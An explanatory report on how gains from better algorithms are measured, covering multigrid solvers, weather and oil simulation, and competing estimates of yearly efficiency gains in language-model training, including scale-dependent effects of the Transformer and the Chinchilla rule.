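Someone who wants to break many keys of the same length can also reduce the work per key by sharing part of it among them. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a method found by Google DeepMind's AI agents that cuts the work for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30 compared with earlier techniques. That figure applies to a batch of keys, so it does not belong in the record for factoring a single number.

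### Fusion simulation and the move to multigrid

Scientific simulations raise a similar problem, because researchers usually use faster hardware to run more detailed models. *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (Keyes et al., 2004) plots progress in simulating magnetic fusion, in which magnetic fields confine a hot gas so that atomic nuclei can join and release energy. It measures progress by "effective" speed, which counts a method that needs a tenth of the operations as a tenfold increase in computer speed.

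The graph Grace reproduces shows hardware as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with other lines for gains from software in what seem to be several applications. Software contributed about as much as hardware. But the report gave little explanation of the lines, and its purpose was to win support for large simulations. Grace therefore suspects that the report's examples were chosen because they had improved quickly.

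The same report credits algorithms with an even larger gain in simulations of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995, computers became about a thousand times as fast, doubling in speed every 2.5 years, while the algorithms became about ten million times as fast, doubling every 13 months. The authors had reason to select this case too.

Grid equations, which appear throughout physics, show how such large gains are possible. Suppose you want to find the steady temperature inside a cube whose faces have known temperatures. A program divides the cube into a grid of k³ points, k along each edge. The temperature at each interior point must equal the average temperature of its six neighbours, which gives about k³ equations to solve together.

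Direct elimination solves one equation for one unknown and substitutes the result into the others. Each equation starts with only seven terms, but the substitutions soon connect points that were not neighbours, and an equation can grow to about k² terms. Removing one unknown then takes about k⁴ operations, so removing all k³ of them takes about k⁷.

Relaxation begins with a guess and repeatedly replaces each temperature with the average of its neighbours. This quickly removes errors that vary sharply from point to point, but an error that stretches across the whole cube shrinks very slowly, because each sweep carries information only one point further. Relaxation needs about k² sweeps of k³ points, or k⁵ operations.

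Multigrid uses relaxation only to remove error that varies sharply from point to point, which takes a few sweeps. The remaining error is smooth, so the program can represent it on a grid with half as many points on each side. The error varies more sharply from point to point on that grid, so a few more sweeps reduce it. The program continues to coarser grids and then carries the corrections back to the finest one. Each grid has an eighth as many points as the last, so all the coarser grids together add only about a seventh to the work. The number of rounds needed barely depends on k, so the total is about k³ operations.

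| Points on each side | Elimination, k⁷ | Relaxation, k⁵ | Multigrid, k³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 × 10¹² | 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10²¹ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁹ |

On the smaller grid, multigrid is in theory about 17 million times faster than elimination. Multigrid might need a hundred or more operations per point, so the practical speedup is probably closer to a hundred thousand times. On the larger grid, the speedup is tens of thousands of times greater. Faster computers made larger grids practical, so part of multigrid's benefit depended on better hardware.

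### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing power contributes to simulations that people use. As they did for chess and Go, they regressed results on the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Result measured | Effect of ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Temperature error three days ahead | 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
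| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that find oil | 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

The weather result is the best supported. The US weather agency NOAA reduced the error in its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while its computing power grew by 48% a year. At that rate of growth, the regression attributes about 2.5°F of the 2.8°F reduction to computing power. But satellites, other instruments and forecasting methods improved over the same years, so the regression may overstate the effect of computing power, as it may for chess.

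According to Thompson and colleagues, NOAA also tests the effect directly. Before it buys a faster computer, it can run a calculation for two hours instead of the usual one and see whether the forecast improves.

Weather models use so much computing because finer grids require far more calculation. According to Thompson and colleagues, doubling the resolution takes eight times as much computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) went from a grid spacing of 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule took nearly 13,000 times as much computation. Forecasters also repeat a run with slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the forecast is, which can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100.

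The protein result is much weaker. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from a regular competition in predicting protein shapes, and only five gave enough information to estimate computing power. With so few data points, the 95% confidence interval around 6.7 runs from about 2 to 11. Two of the five are AlphaFold 1 and 2, neural networks from DeepMind, so the estimate mixes progress in machine learning with progress in simulation.

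For oil, Thompson and colleagues set out to study four companies but kept only BP. Two had too few data points, and Chevron's recorded success rate often jumped between 0% and 100% from one year to the next. The BP regression has to separate the benefit of more computing power from the growing difficulty of finding oil, since the easiest oil had already gone. At a fixed level of computing power, the success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would add about 230 points, while the yearly decline would subtract nearly 300. A success rate cannot change by more than 100 points, so the regression cannot give a reliable size for either effect.

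In oil exploration, too, a method had to wait for hardware. Geologists map rock by recording how sound waves reflect from it. An early description of doing this in three dimensions called the calculation "computationally prohibitive", and it became practical only in 1982, because computing had become cheaper. About 70% of wells succeed with the three-dimensional method, compared with 30–35% without it. Both the method and the machines were necessary, so there is no one correct way to divide the credit.

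### Learned weather models

Learned weather models have greatly reduced the computing and energy needed to produce individual forecasts. A neural network predicts the next state of the weather from patterns in past records instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. ECMWF began running its learned model, AIFS, as a regular service in February 2025, and said that a forecast took about a thousandth of the energy used by its physics-based model. In December 2025, NOAA introduced a learned global model, AIGFS, and said that a 16-day forecast needed 0.3% of the computing used by its conventional model.

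These savings are not strictly algorithmic speedups of 1,000-fold or 300-fold, because the old and new models do not produce the same forecast. AIFS started with a grid spacing of about 30 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based model. By the eightfold rule, coarsening the physics-based model's grid to 30 kilometres would cut its computation about 37-fold, though it would also make the forecast worse. But AIFS is more accurate than the finer physics-based model on many measures, so the coarser grid alone does not explain the gain. NOAA's first version was better at predicting the paths of tropical storms but worse at predicting their strength.

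As with Stockfish's neural network, the comparison leaves out the computation used for training. The training data came largely from reconstructions of past weather, which ECMWF produced by combining decades of observations with a physics-based model. Both learned models also take their starting conditions from the conventional forecasting system, so the weather centres still have to run it.

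## How efficiency gains are measured in machine learning

The computing saved by a learned weather model is hard to measure because its forecasts differ from those of the model it replaces. The same problem arises throughout machine learning, because nobody can specify the exact output a program should give for every photograph or unfinished sentence. Researchers therefore compare methods by the training compute each needs to reach a chosen test score. This measure excludes the compute needed to run the trained program.

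In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown retrained popular open-source networks and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. It improved faster in translation, where a 2017 model matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a doubling about every six months.

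Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to published results instead of retraining old networks. They found that the compute needed for a given score in image recognition halved every nine months. *Direct approach interactive model*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the 80% interval for this efficiency gain as 1.8-fold to sixfold a year. The slower rate that Hernandez and Brown found is just below that range. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45% of the progress in image recognition to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

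In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Dorner (2021) counted trials rather than operations. On video games and simulated physics tasks, the number of trials needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, according to a summary by Ho and colleagues. A method that needs fewer trials may not use less training compute, because it may do more calculation on each one.

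### Effective parameters, effective data and effective compute

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The usual measure of its error is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Ho and colleagues used losses on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection, because researchers have tested models on both for many years.

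They started from a scaling law, an equation that earlier researchers had fitted to the results of training many models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since language is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from a finite model and finite text, and A, B, α and β are constants.

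To bring in better algorithms, Ho and colleagues assume that each year of progress has the same effect as enlarging the model and the training text by a fixed percentage:

effective parameters = N × exp(g_N × t)

effective data = D × exp(g_D × t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date. Putting effective data into the scaling law in place of D turns the last term into

(B/D^β) × exp(−β × g_D × t)

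The fit estimates β from models trained on different amounts of text, and the product β × g_D from the fall in loss over time. Dividing the product by β gives g_D. The corresponding value for parameters is calculated the same way.

Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so training compute C is about 6ND. Replacing N and D with their effective values gives

effective compute = C × exp((g_N + g_D) × t)

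and the doubling time from algorithms alone is

T = ln 2 ÷ (g_N + g_D)

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data doubled every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, even with no additional chips.

Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of this equation and tested each by predicting every model's loss from the data on all the others. Most versions left out E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data. The preferred version gave the doubling time of 8.4 months. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gave 7.8 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of between 1.6-fold and 256-fold per year.

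Even at the central rate, algorithms contributed less than hardware and spending. Between 2014 and 2023, physical training compute grew about a million-fold, against the extrapolated 22,000-fold for algorithms. Physical compute therefore accounted for slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute, counted in factors of ten. Ho and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. The order can matter a lot, as in the comparison of Rebel and Stockfish. By this measure, larger models and more data supplied 60–95% of the improvement and better algorithms 5–40%.

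### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on a fixed text is a poor guide to whether a model can write a working program or solve a mathematics problem. Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, measure such abilities more directly, but models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, so it covers only a few years of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each of 179 models a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve with its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, much as an expected chess score depends on the difference between two players' Elo ratings.

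They then assumed that capability grows with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

In this equation, k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe, meaning the algorithms and the data together. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within each family differ in size but share a recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

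That result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Taking k from the oldest Llama family gives a gain of fivefold a year, from Llama 2 fourfold, and from Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Including the uncertainty in each, the estimates range from 1-fold to 50-fold. Taking k from all models together lowers the estimate to about threefold, which is probably too low because the slope for compute then includes some of the benefit of better recipes, as it can in the chess regressions. A regression on compute and release date gives twentyfold.

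Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In their model,

growth in task length = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

where the growth rates are logarithmic and γ is the sensitivity of task length to compute. With an estimate of γ, one can solve for algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 3.5-fold a year. They checked the relationship between compute and task length on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted both fairly well, but the gains seemed to level off in the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

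### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates come from the simplest method. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to their training compute over time. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in training compute per year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data was 57-fold.

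Scher defines catch-up progress as the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Progress at the frontier is the extra capability that better methods would give the best models at a fixed amount of compute. Catch-up can be much faster because later developers know that the goal is possible and can train a small model on the output of the large model that got there first. The rate of catch-up affects how quickly a capability spreads to developers with small budgets, but it can greatly overstate how fast the leading developers would improve without more compute.

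Rohin Shah, a co-author of the benchmark paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues, objected that Scher's results were too scattered to trust, because the yearly saving ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the level. He also suspected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the median saving stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong, and agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catching up.

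Scher and Shah then made forecasts about the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. Their forecasts were close, so they disagreed mainly about how well such a drop measures algorithmic progress. Shah expected the drop to exceed real algorithmic progress, partly because later developers tune their models to the benchmarks.

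### Estimates from prices

The price of using a model offers evidence of efficiency gains that doesn't depend on guesses about training compute. In *Price of Progress* (2025), which Scher quotes, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of competition on profit margins, they looked only at open models, which any company can download and run. After they also divided out the falling price of hardware, the remaining decline was about threefold a year.

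Price comparisons have to use the price of a whole task rather than the price per token. Scher's own figures show the price per token falling 82-fold a year on his weighted average, but newer models often generate far more tokens before they answer, which cancels part of the saving. The threefold estimate also concerns the cost of running a model rather than training one. A developer who spends more on training can often get the same performance from a smaller model that is cheaper to run, so the two kinds of efficiency need not improve together.

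Anson Ho, who was lead author on both *Algorithmic progress in language models* and the benchmark paper, reviewed the estimates in early 2026 in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI*. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and he added that the guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on fixed texts | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
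| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Length of task | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher (2025), catch-up only | Index of ten benchmarks | 16- to 57-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around an overall view of 20) |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Price of a given benchmark score | 3-fold | |
| Epoch AI (2026), Anson Ho's judgement | All of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

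The range for the 2024 estimate is the one originally published. Anson Ho's review, which uses updated data, gives a wider range of 1.5 to 64. The range for Whitfill and colleagues also comes from Ho's review, which rounds their central estimate to 3. Ho thinks it is unlikely to be a coincidence that different methods are all consistent with several-fold gains a year. But the methods are less independent than they look, because several use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

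### Few models, and laboratories that choose their own compute

Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so a trend line may pass through only three or four models, and a single pair can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a 244 million-fold saving (5¹²) in a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues use this example to warn about their own method of estimating savings directly from the data, which produced rates from 2-fold to 400-fold.

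*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a bias that more data would not remove. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024, every laboratory has algorithms of the same quality in a given year. In practice, some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and they can choose how much data and compute to train with after seeing how well their methods do in small experiments.

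If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most training text, the fitted effect of text includes part of the effect of the algorithms, and β is too high. The estimated yearly gain in data efficiency is then too low, because it is the fitted product divided by β. If a laboratory with better algorithms uses less text because it can still lead that way, β can be too low and the estimated gain too high.

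Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true gain of 45% a year. The estimated gain was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's algorithms and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on a guess about how much the simulated laboratories differ.

The direction of the real bias is unclear. The leading laboratories plausibly have both the best algorithms and the most data, which would make the published rate too low. Whitfill's one piece of evidence suggests that the rate is too high. In experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, β was about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, efficiency would double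 every six years instead of every 8.4 months.

Whitfill presents this as a first pass, because the two values could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Anson Ho nevertheless calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". One way to avoid the problem when estimating the effect of compute is to use model families with a common recipe, as the 2025 benchmark paper does, but its estimate relies on only a dozen models. Retraining old and new methods under the same conditions would be more convincing. Hernandez and Brown did that for image recognition and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, so rapid progress in machine learning is not purely a product of selection bias, although their result doesn't establish the rate for language.

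### Tuning to the test

A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions without making the model more useful. This would inflate every estimate in the table that relies on benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing nine recent benchmarks that major developers had reported in their own publicity or papers with ten that they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two months of normal progress. Randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced a similar gap.

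The test makes a large distortion less likely, at least between those two groups, but it would miss any tuning that raised scores on both. Anson Ho thinks benchmark tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because models carry over at least some of their improvement to new tasks.

### Post-training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it further training, called post-training, to follow instructions and, more recently, to reason at length before answering. Ho and colleagues excluded post-training from their 2024 estimate, and later studies cover it only in part, because little public information exists on how much compute it uses. Leaving it out could make the estimates too low. Epoch AI's review cites work that found that individual post-training techniques improved models as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would.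 The review puts the gain from the first reasoning models at about tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

However, reasoning models also shift computation from training to use, and a measure based only on training compute counts that shift as a saving. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was about seven and a half months older, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of around 40-fold a year, but the new model cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens for each answer. The running cost adds to the price of ordinary commercial work, but Scher thinks it matters little when the concern is whether a model can do something dangerous at all.

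### Better data and distillation

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model's training recipe should be about a million times as efficient. Yet both models are transformers, the design behind nearly all recent language models, and Anson Ho doubts that design changes could explain so large a gain. He thinks most of it came from better data, and credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages. They now filter and rewrite text, generate new text with other models, and spend billions of dollars a year on data, including exercises written by experts. A model trained on text similar to the tasks in a test needs less text to do well on that test.

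Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, can save even more. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the model it copied, BERT, and took about 3% of the compute to train. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, so only someone who already has BERT saves that much. Distillation doesn't help anyone build a model better than the best existing one, so the saving shouldn't be counted as growth in effective compute at the frontier.

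The evidence is mixed on how much distillation affects the published rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled, and including them lowered the estimate only slightly, from sixfold a year to fivefold. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may be distilled too.

Better data is also a weaker explanation for the 2024 estimate than for estimates based on benchmarks. A textbook-like training set can raise a model's mathematics scores without making it much better at predicting a random Wikipedia article. Ho and colleagues' equation cannot separate better text from better use of the same text, since either would appear as growth in effective data.

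Whether gains from better training data count as algorithmic progress depends partly on the definition. Programs can choose which web pages to keep and generate exercises, so improvements in the data can themselves be seen as algorithmic. Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" for algorithms and data together. The distinction matters more when machine learning is compared with sorting or factoring, because progress on those problems doesn't come from better input data.

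### Counting the innovations

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) listed the known improvements and estimated how much each contributed. He says he has never trained a language model. He puts the total gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the correct choice of its settings.

Most of Byrnes's figures come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. He assigns a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model, and less than 1.5 to five smaller changes combined. He allows another factor of 2 for tricks the experiments did not cover, which brings the product to about 9. He treats data separately, as well as methods that let a model handle longer texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify.

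Byrnes also excludes the work of fitting programs to particular chips. This can make a crude first version many times faster, but the gain is limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Large training runs between 2019 and 2025 used 30% to 55%, according to figures a commenter collected. Byrnes suspects that optimizing programs for chips leads to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its use of their capacity falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They may report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the company has only kept its old efficiency on more chips. This is one reason he doubts an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. Other commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which could be higher than in the past.

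The strongest objection to the tally is that it leaves too much out. One commenter listed fifteen techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments had not tested, and claimed that one of them, a training method called Muon, doubles efficiency by itself. One of the experimenters confirmed that their paper covers only innovations up to mid-2023. The same commenter pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, reached the same score on a common-sense benchmark as two 2023 models with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books, so its advantage could just as well have come from the data.

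As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms a factor of 5, better use of the chips a factor of 2.5 and better data a factor of 8. Without the hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The total is well documented, but his split is guesswork, and other sets of factors would also multiply to 600.

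If Byrnes is right, the 2024 estimate of a halving every eight months needs another explanation, because it is based on loss on a fixed text, which better data can do little to improve. He accepts the explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which also appears in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. According to this explanation, a few early innovations, especially the transformer, save more compute as training compute grows, so continued spending on compute can look like a steady supply of new algorithms.

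## Speedups that grow with problem size or compute

A single innovation can save more computation as problems get bigger. Nearest-neighbour search, for example, finds which of n stored points is closest to a new one, such as the café nearest to someone's phone. The obvious method measures the distance to every café, which takes n steps. A better method first divides the map into nested regions. Each step of a search then rules out about half of the remaining cafés, so the search takes about log₂ n steps.

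| Cafés (n) | Steps to scan them all | Steps with regions | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 13 | 750 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 20 | 50,000 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 27 | about 4 million |

Sherry and Thompson use this family to show how strongly a measured gain depends on n. This dependence is also why their median rate rises from 6% a year at a thousand items to 28% at a billion.

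Suppose a company installs the better program once, and its database then grows from a hundred cafés to a hundred million over twelve years. The speedup over scanning grows 250,000-fold, or 2.8-fold a year, although nobody has changed the program. This is nearly the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, but only by coincidence, since the twelve years are arbitrary. An analyst who saw only the yearly speedups could easily conclude, wrongly, that new algorithms were arriving steadily.

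### The same mechanism in neural networks

In machine learning, training compute corresponds to n. A language model's reducible loss, the part that training can remove, tends to fall as a power of training compute C. Suppose it is A·C^(−a) for an old method and B·C^(−b) for a new one, where A, B, a and b come from experiments and are not the constants in the earlier scaling law. A larger a or b means the loss falls faster as compute grows.

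The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's compute, C, divided by the compute C′ with which the new method reaches the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

B·C′^(−b) = A·C^(−a)

C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

gain = C ÷ C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is greater than a, the gain grows with compute, so the new method is a scale-dependent improvement. Epoch AI's review illustrates the difference on a chart of capability against compute, where a scale-independent improvement shifts the line sideways and a scale-dependent one also makes it steeper.

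For example, let a be 0.067 and b be 0.089, values close to those measured for two real designs. Suppose a laboratory adopts the new method, never improves it, and multiplies its compute by 4.1 each year, the growth rate for notable AI models. To match its results, a laboratory using the old method would have to multiply its compute by 4.1^(b/a), or about 6.5, each year.

| Years after the switch | Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method would need | Growth in measured efficiency |
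|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 69 | 277 | 4 |
| 6 | 4,750 | 77,000 | 16 |

Each column starts at 1 in the year of the switch. Measured efficiency rises by 59% a year, doubling every 18 months, without any new ideas. If the laboratory stopped adding compute, the rise would stop too. If the old method's budget is the one that grows 4.1-fold, the gain rises by only 42% a year.

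### Testing innovations one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tests whether something like this happened in language models. They started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. For each version, they tried several learning rates (how far training adjusts the parameters at each step) and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

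Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) earlier in each layer. A modern optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler one. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function, which transforms the numbers within a layer, gave a 1.17-fold gain. The schedule for changing the learning rate during training made less than 5% difference.

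The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them by the gain from switching to the Transformer gives a total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare their tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. The size of the overlap is less certain. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55-fold, but their combined gain was 1.33-fold when the team compared fitted curves and 2.7-fold when it compared individual training runs.

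Patel and Han (2026) report similar overlap from a separate experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined publicly known model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years, and trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ operations. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, the newest recipe reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold and the newest text reduced it 12-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, rather than the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied. The oldest recipe was GPT-2, already a Transformer, so the 3.7-fold gain supports the finding that later changes to the Transformer design saved little compute at small scale.

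### LSTMs and Transformers

Before 2017, many language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones in its input.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers ranging from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text. One set of Transformers used modern components and another used those from around 2017. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute, starting at 10¹⁶ operations.

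| Design | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Transformer with modern components | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later refinements helped about equally at every scale tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold, close to the 60-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues say Ho and colleagues attributed to the same change.

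The Transformer also has a larger coefficient, which is a disadvantage when compute is scarce. If the fitted curves held far below the tested range, they would cross at about 10¹³ operations, and the LSTM would be better below that point. For the same reason, a sorting method whose running time grows slowly but has a large constant is slower on short lists.

A laboratory that runs only tiny experiments could reject a method that would be much better at full scale. Forethought concludes that such methods are hard to miss in large experiments. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat a well-tuned LSTM.

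### Dividing compute between model size and text

The other scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow roughly in proportion, a rule named after their model Chinchilla.

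The two rules give similar results at around 10¹⁹ operations but diverge as compute grows. For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, Kaplan's rule prescribes about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule prescribes about 40 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Kaplan's model would be trained on far too little text for its size.

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute wasted by following Kaplan's rule for dividing a compute budget, assuming that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct. The formula gives a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. A gain can therefore depend on scale even if the exponent of the loss curve stays the same, because a mistake in dividing the budget can waste proportionally more compute as the budget grows.

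This calculation shows the value of correcting the rule, but not how much developers actually gained. Many never published how they chose their model sizes, and any who had not followed Kaplan's rule had less to correct.

### Reconstructing the total gain

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their measurements to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. They added a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts, taken from earlier research, and reduced the gains from small refinements to allow for overlap.

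| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360** | **100%** |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The paper's first version gave a larger total, which later work still quotes. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 6,930-fold gain.

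A total speedup of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000-fold over the same period, which is 6.5 times as much. Better text and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) could explain some of the gap, as could a small error in the exponents.

The assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts may also be too low. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that this gain grows with compute, and predicts more than sevenfold at 10²² operations for a model that uses about 3% of its parameters at a time. Using sevenfold instead would raise the total to nearly 12,000 and make the scale-dependent share even larger. But that prediction is for a favourable design, and developers may not have known how to build such models in 2023.

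Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in ten years. Developers with large budgets therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than developers with small budgets.

### The choice of reference algorithm

If a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't rise relative to ordinary Transformers, assuming a constant twofold gain over them.

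The café program likewise improves 2.8-fold a year compared with scanning, but not compared with another program that halves the map at each step. Both figures are correct, but we can't tell from either whether anyone will find a better method next year.

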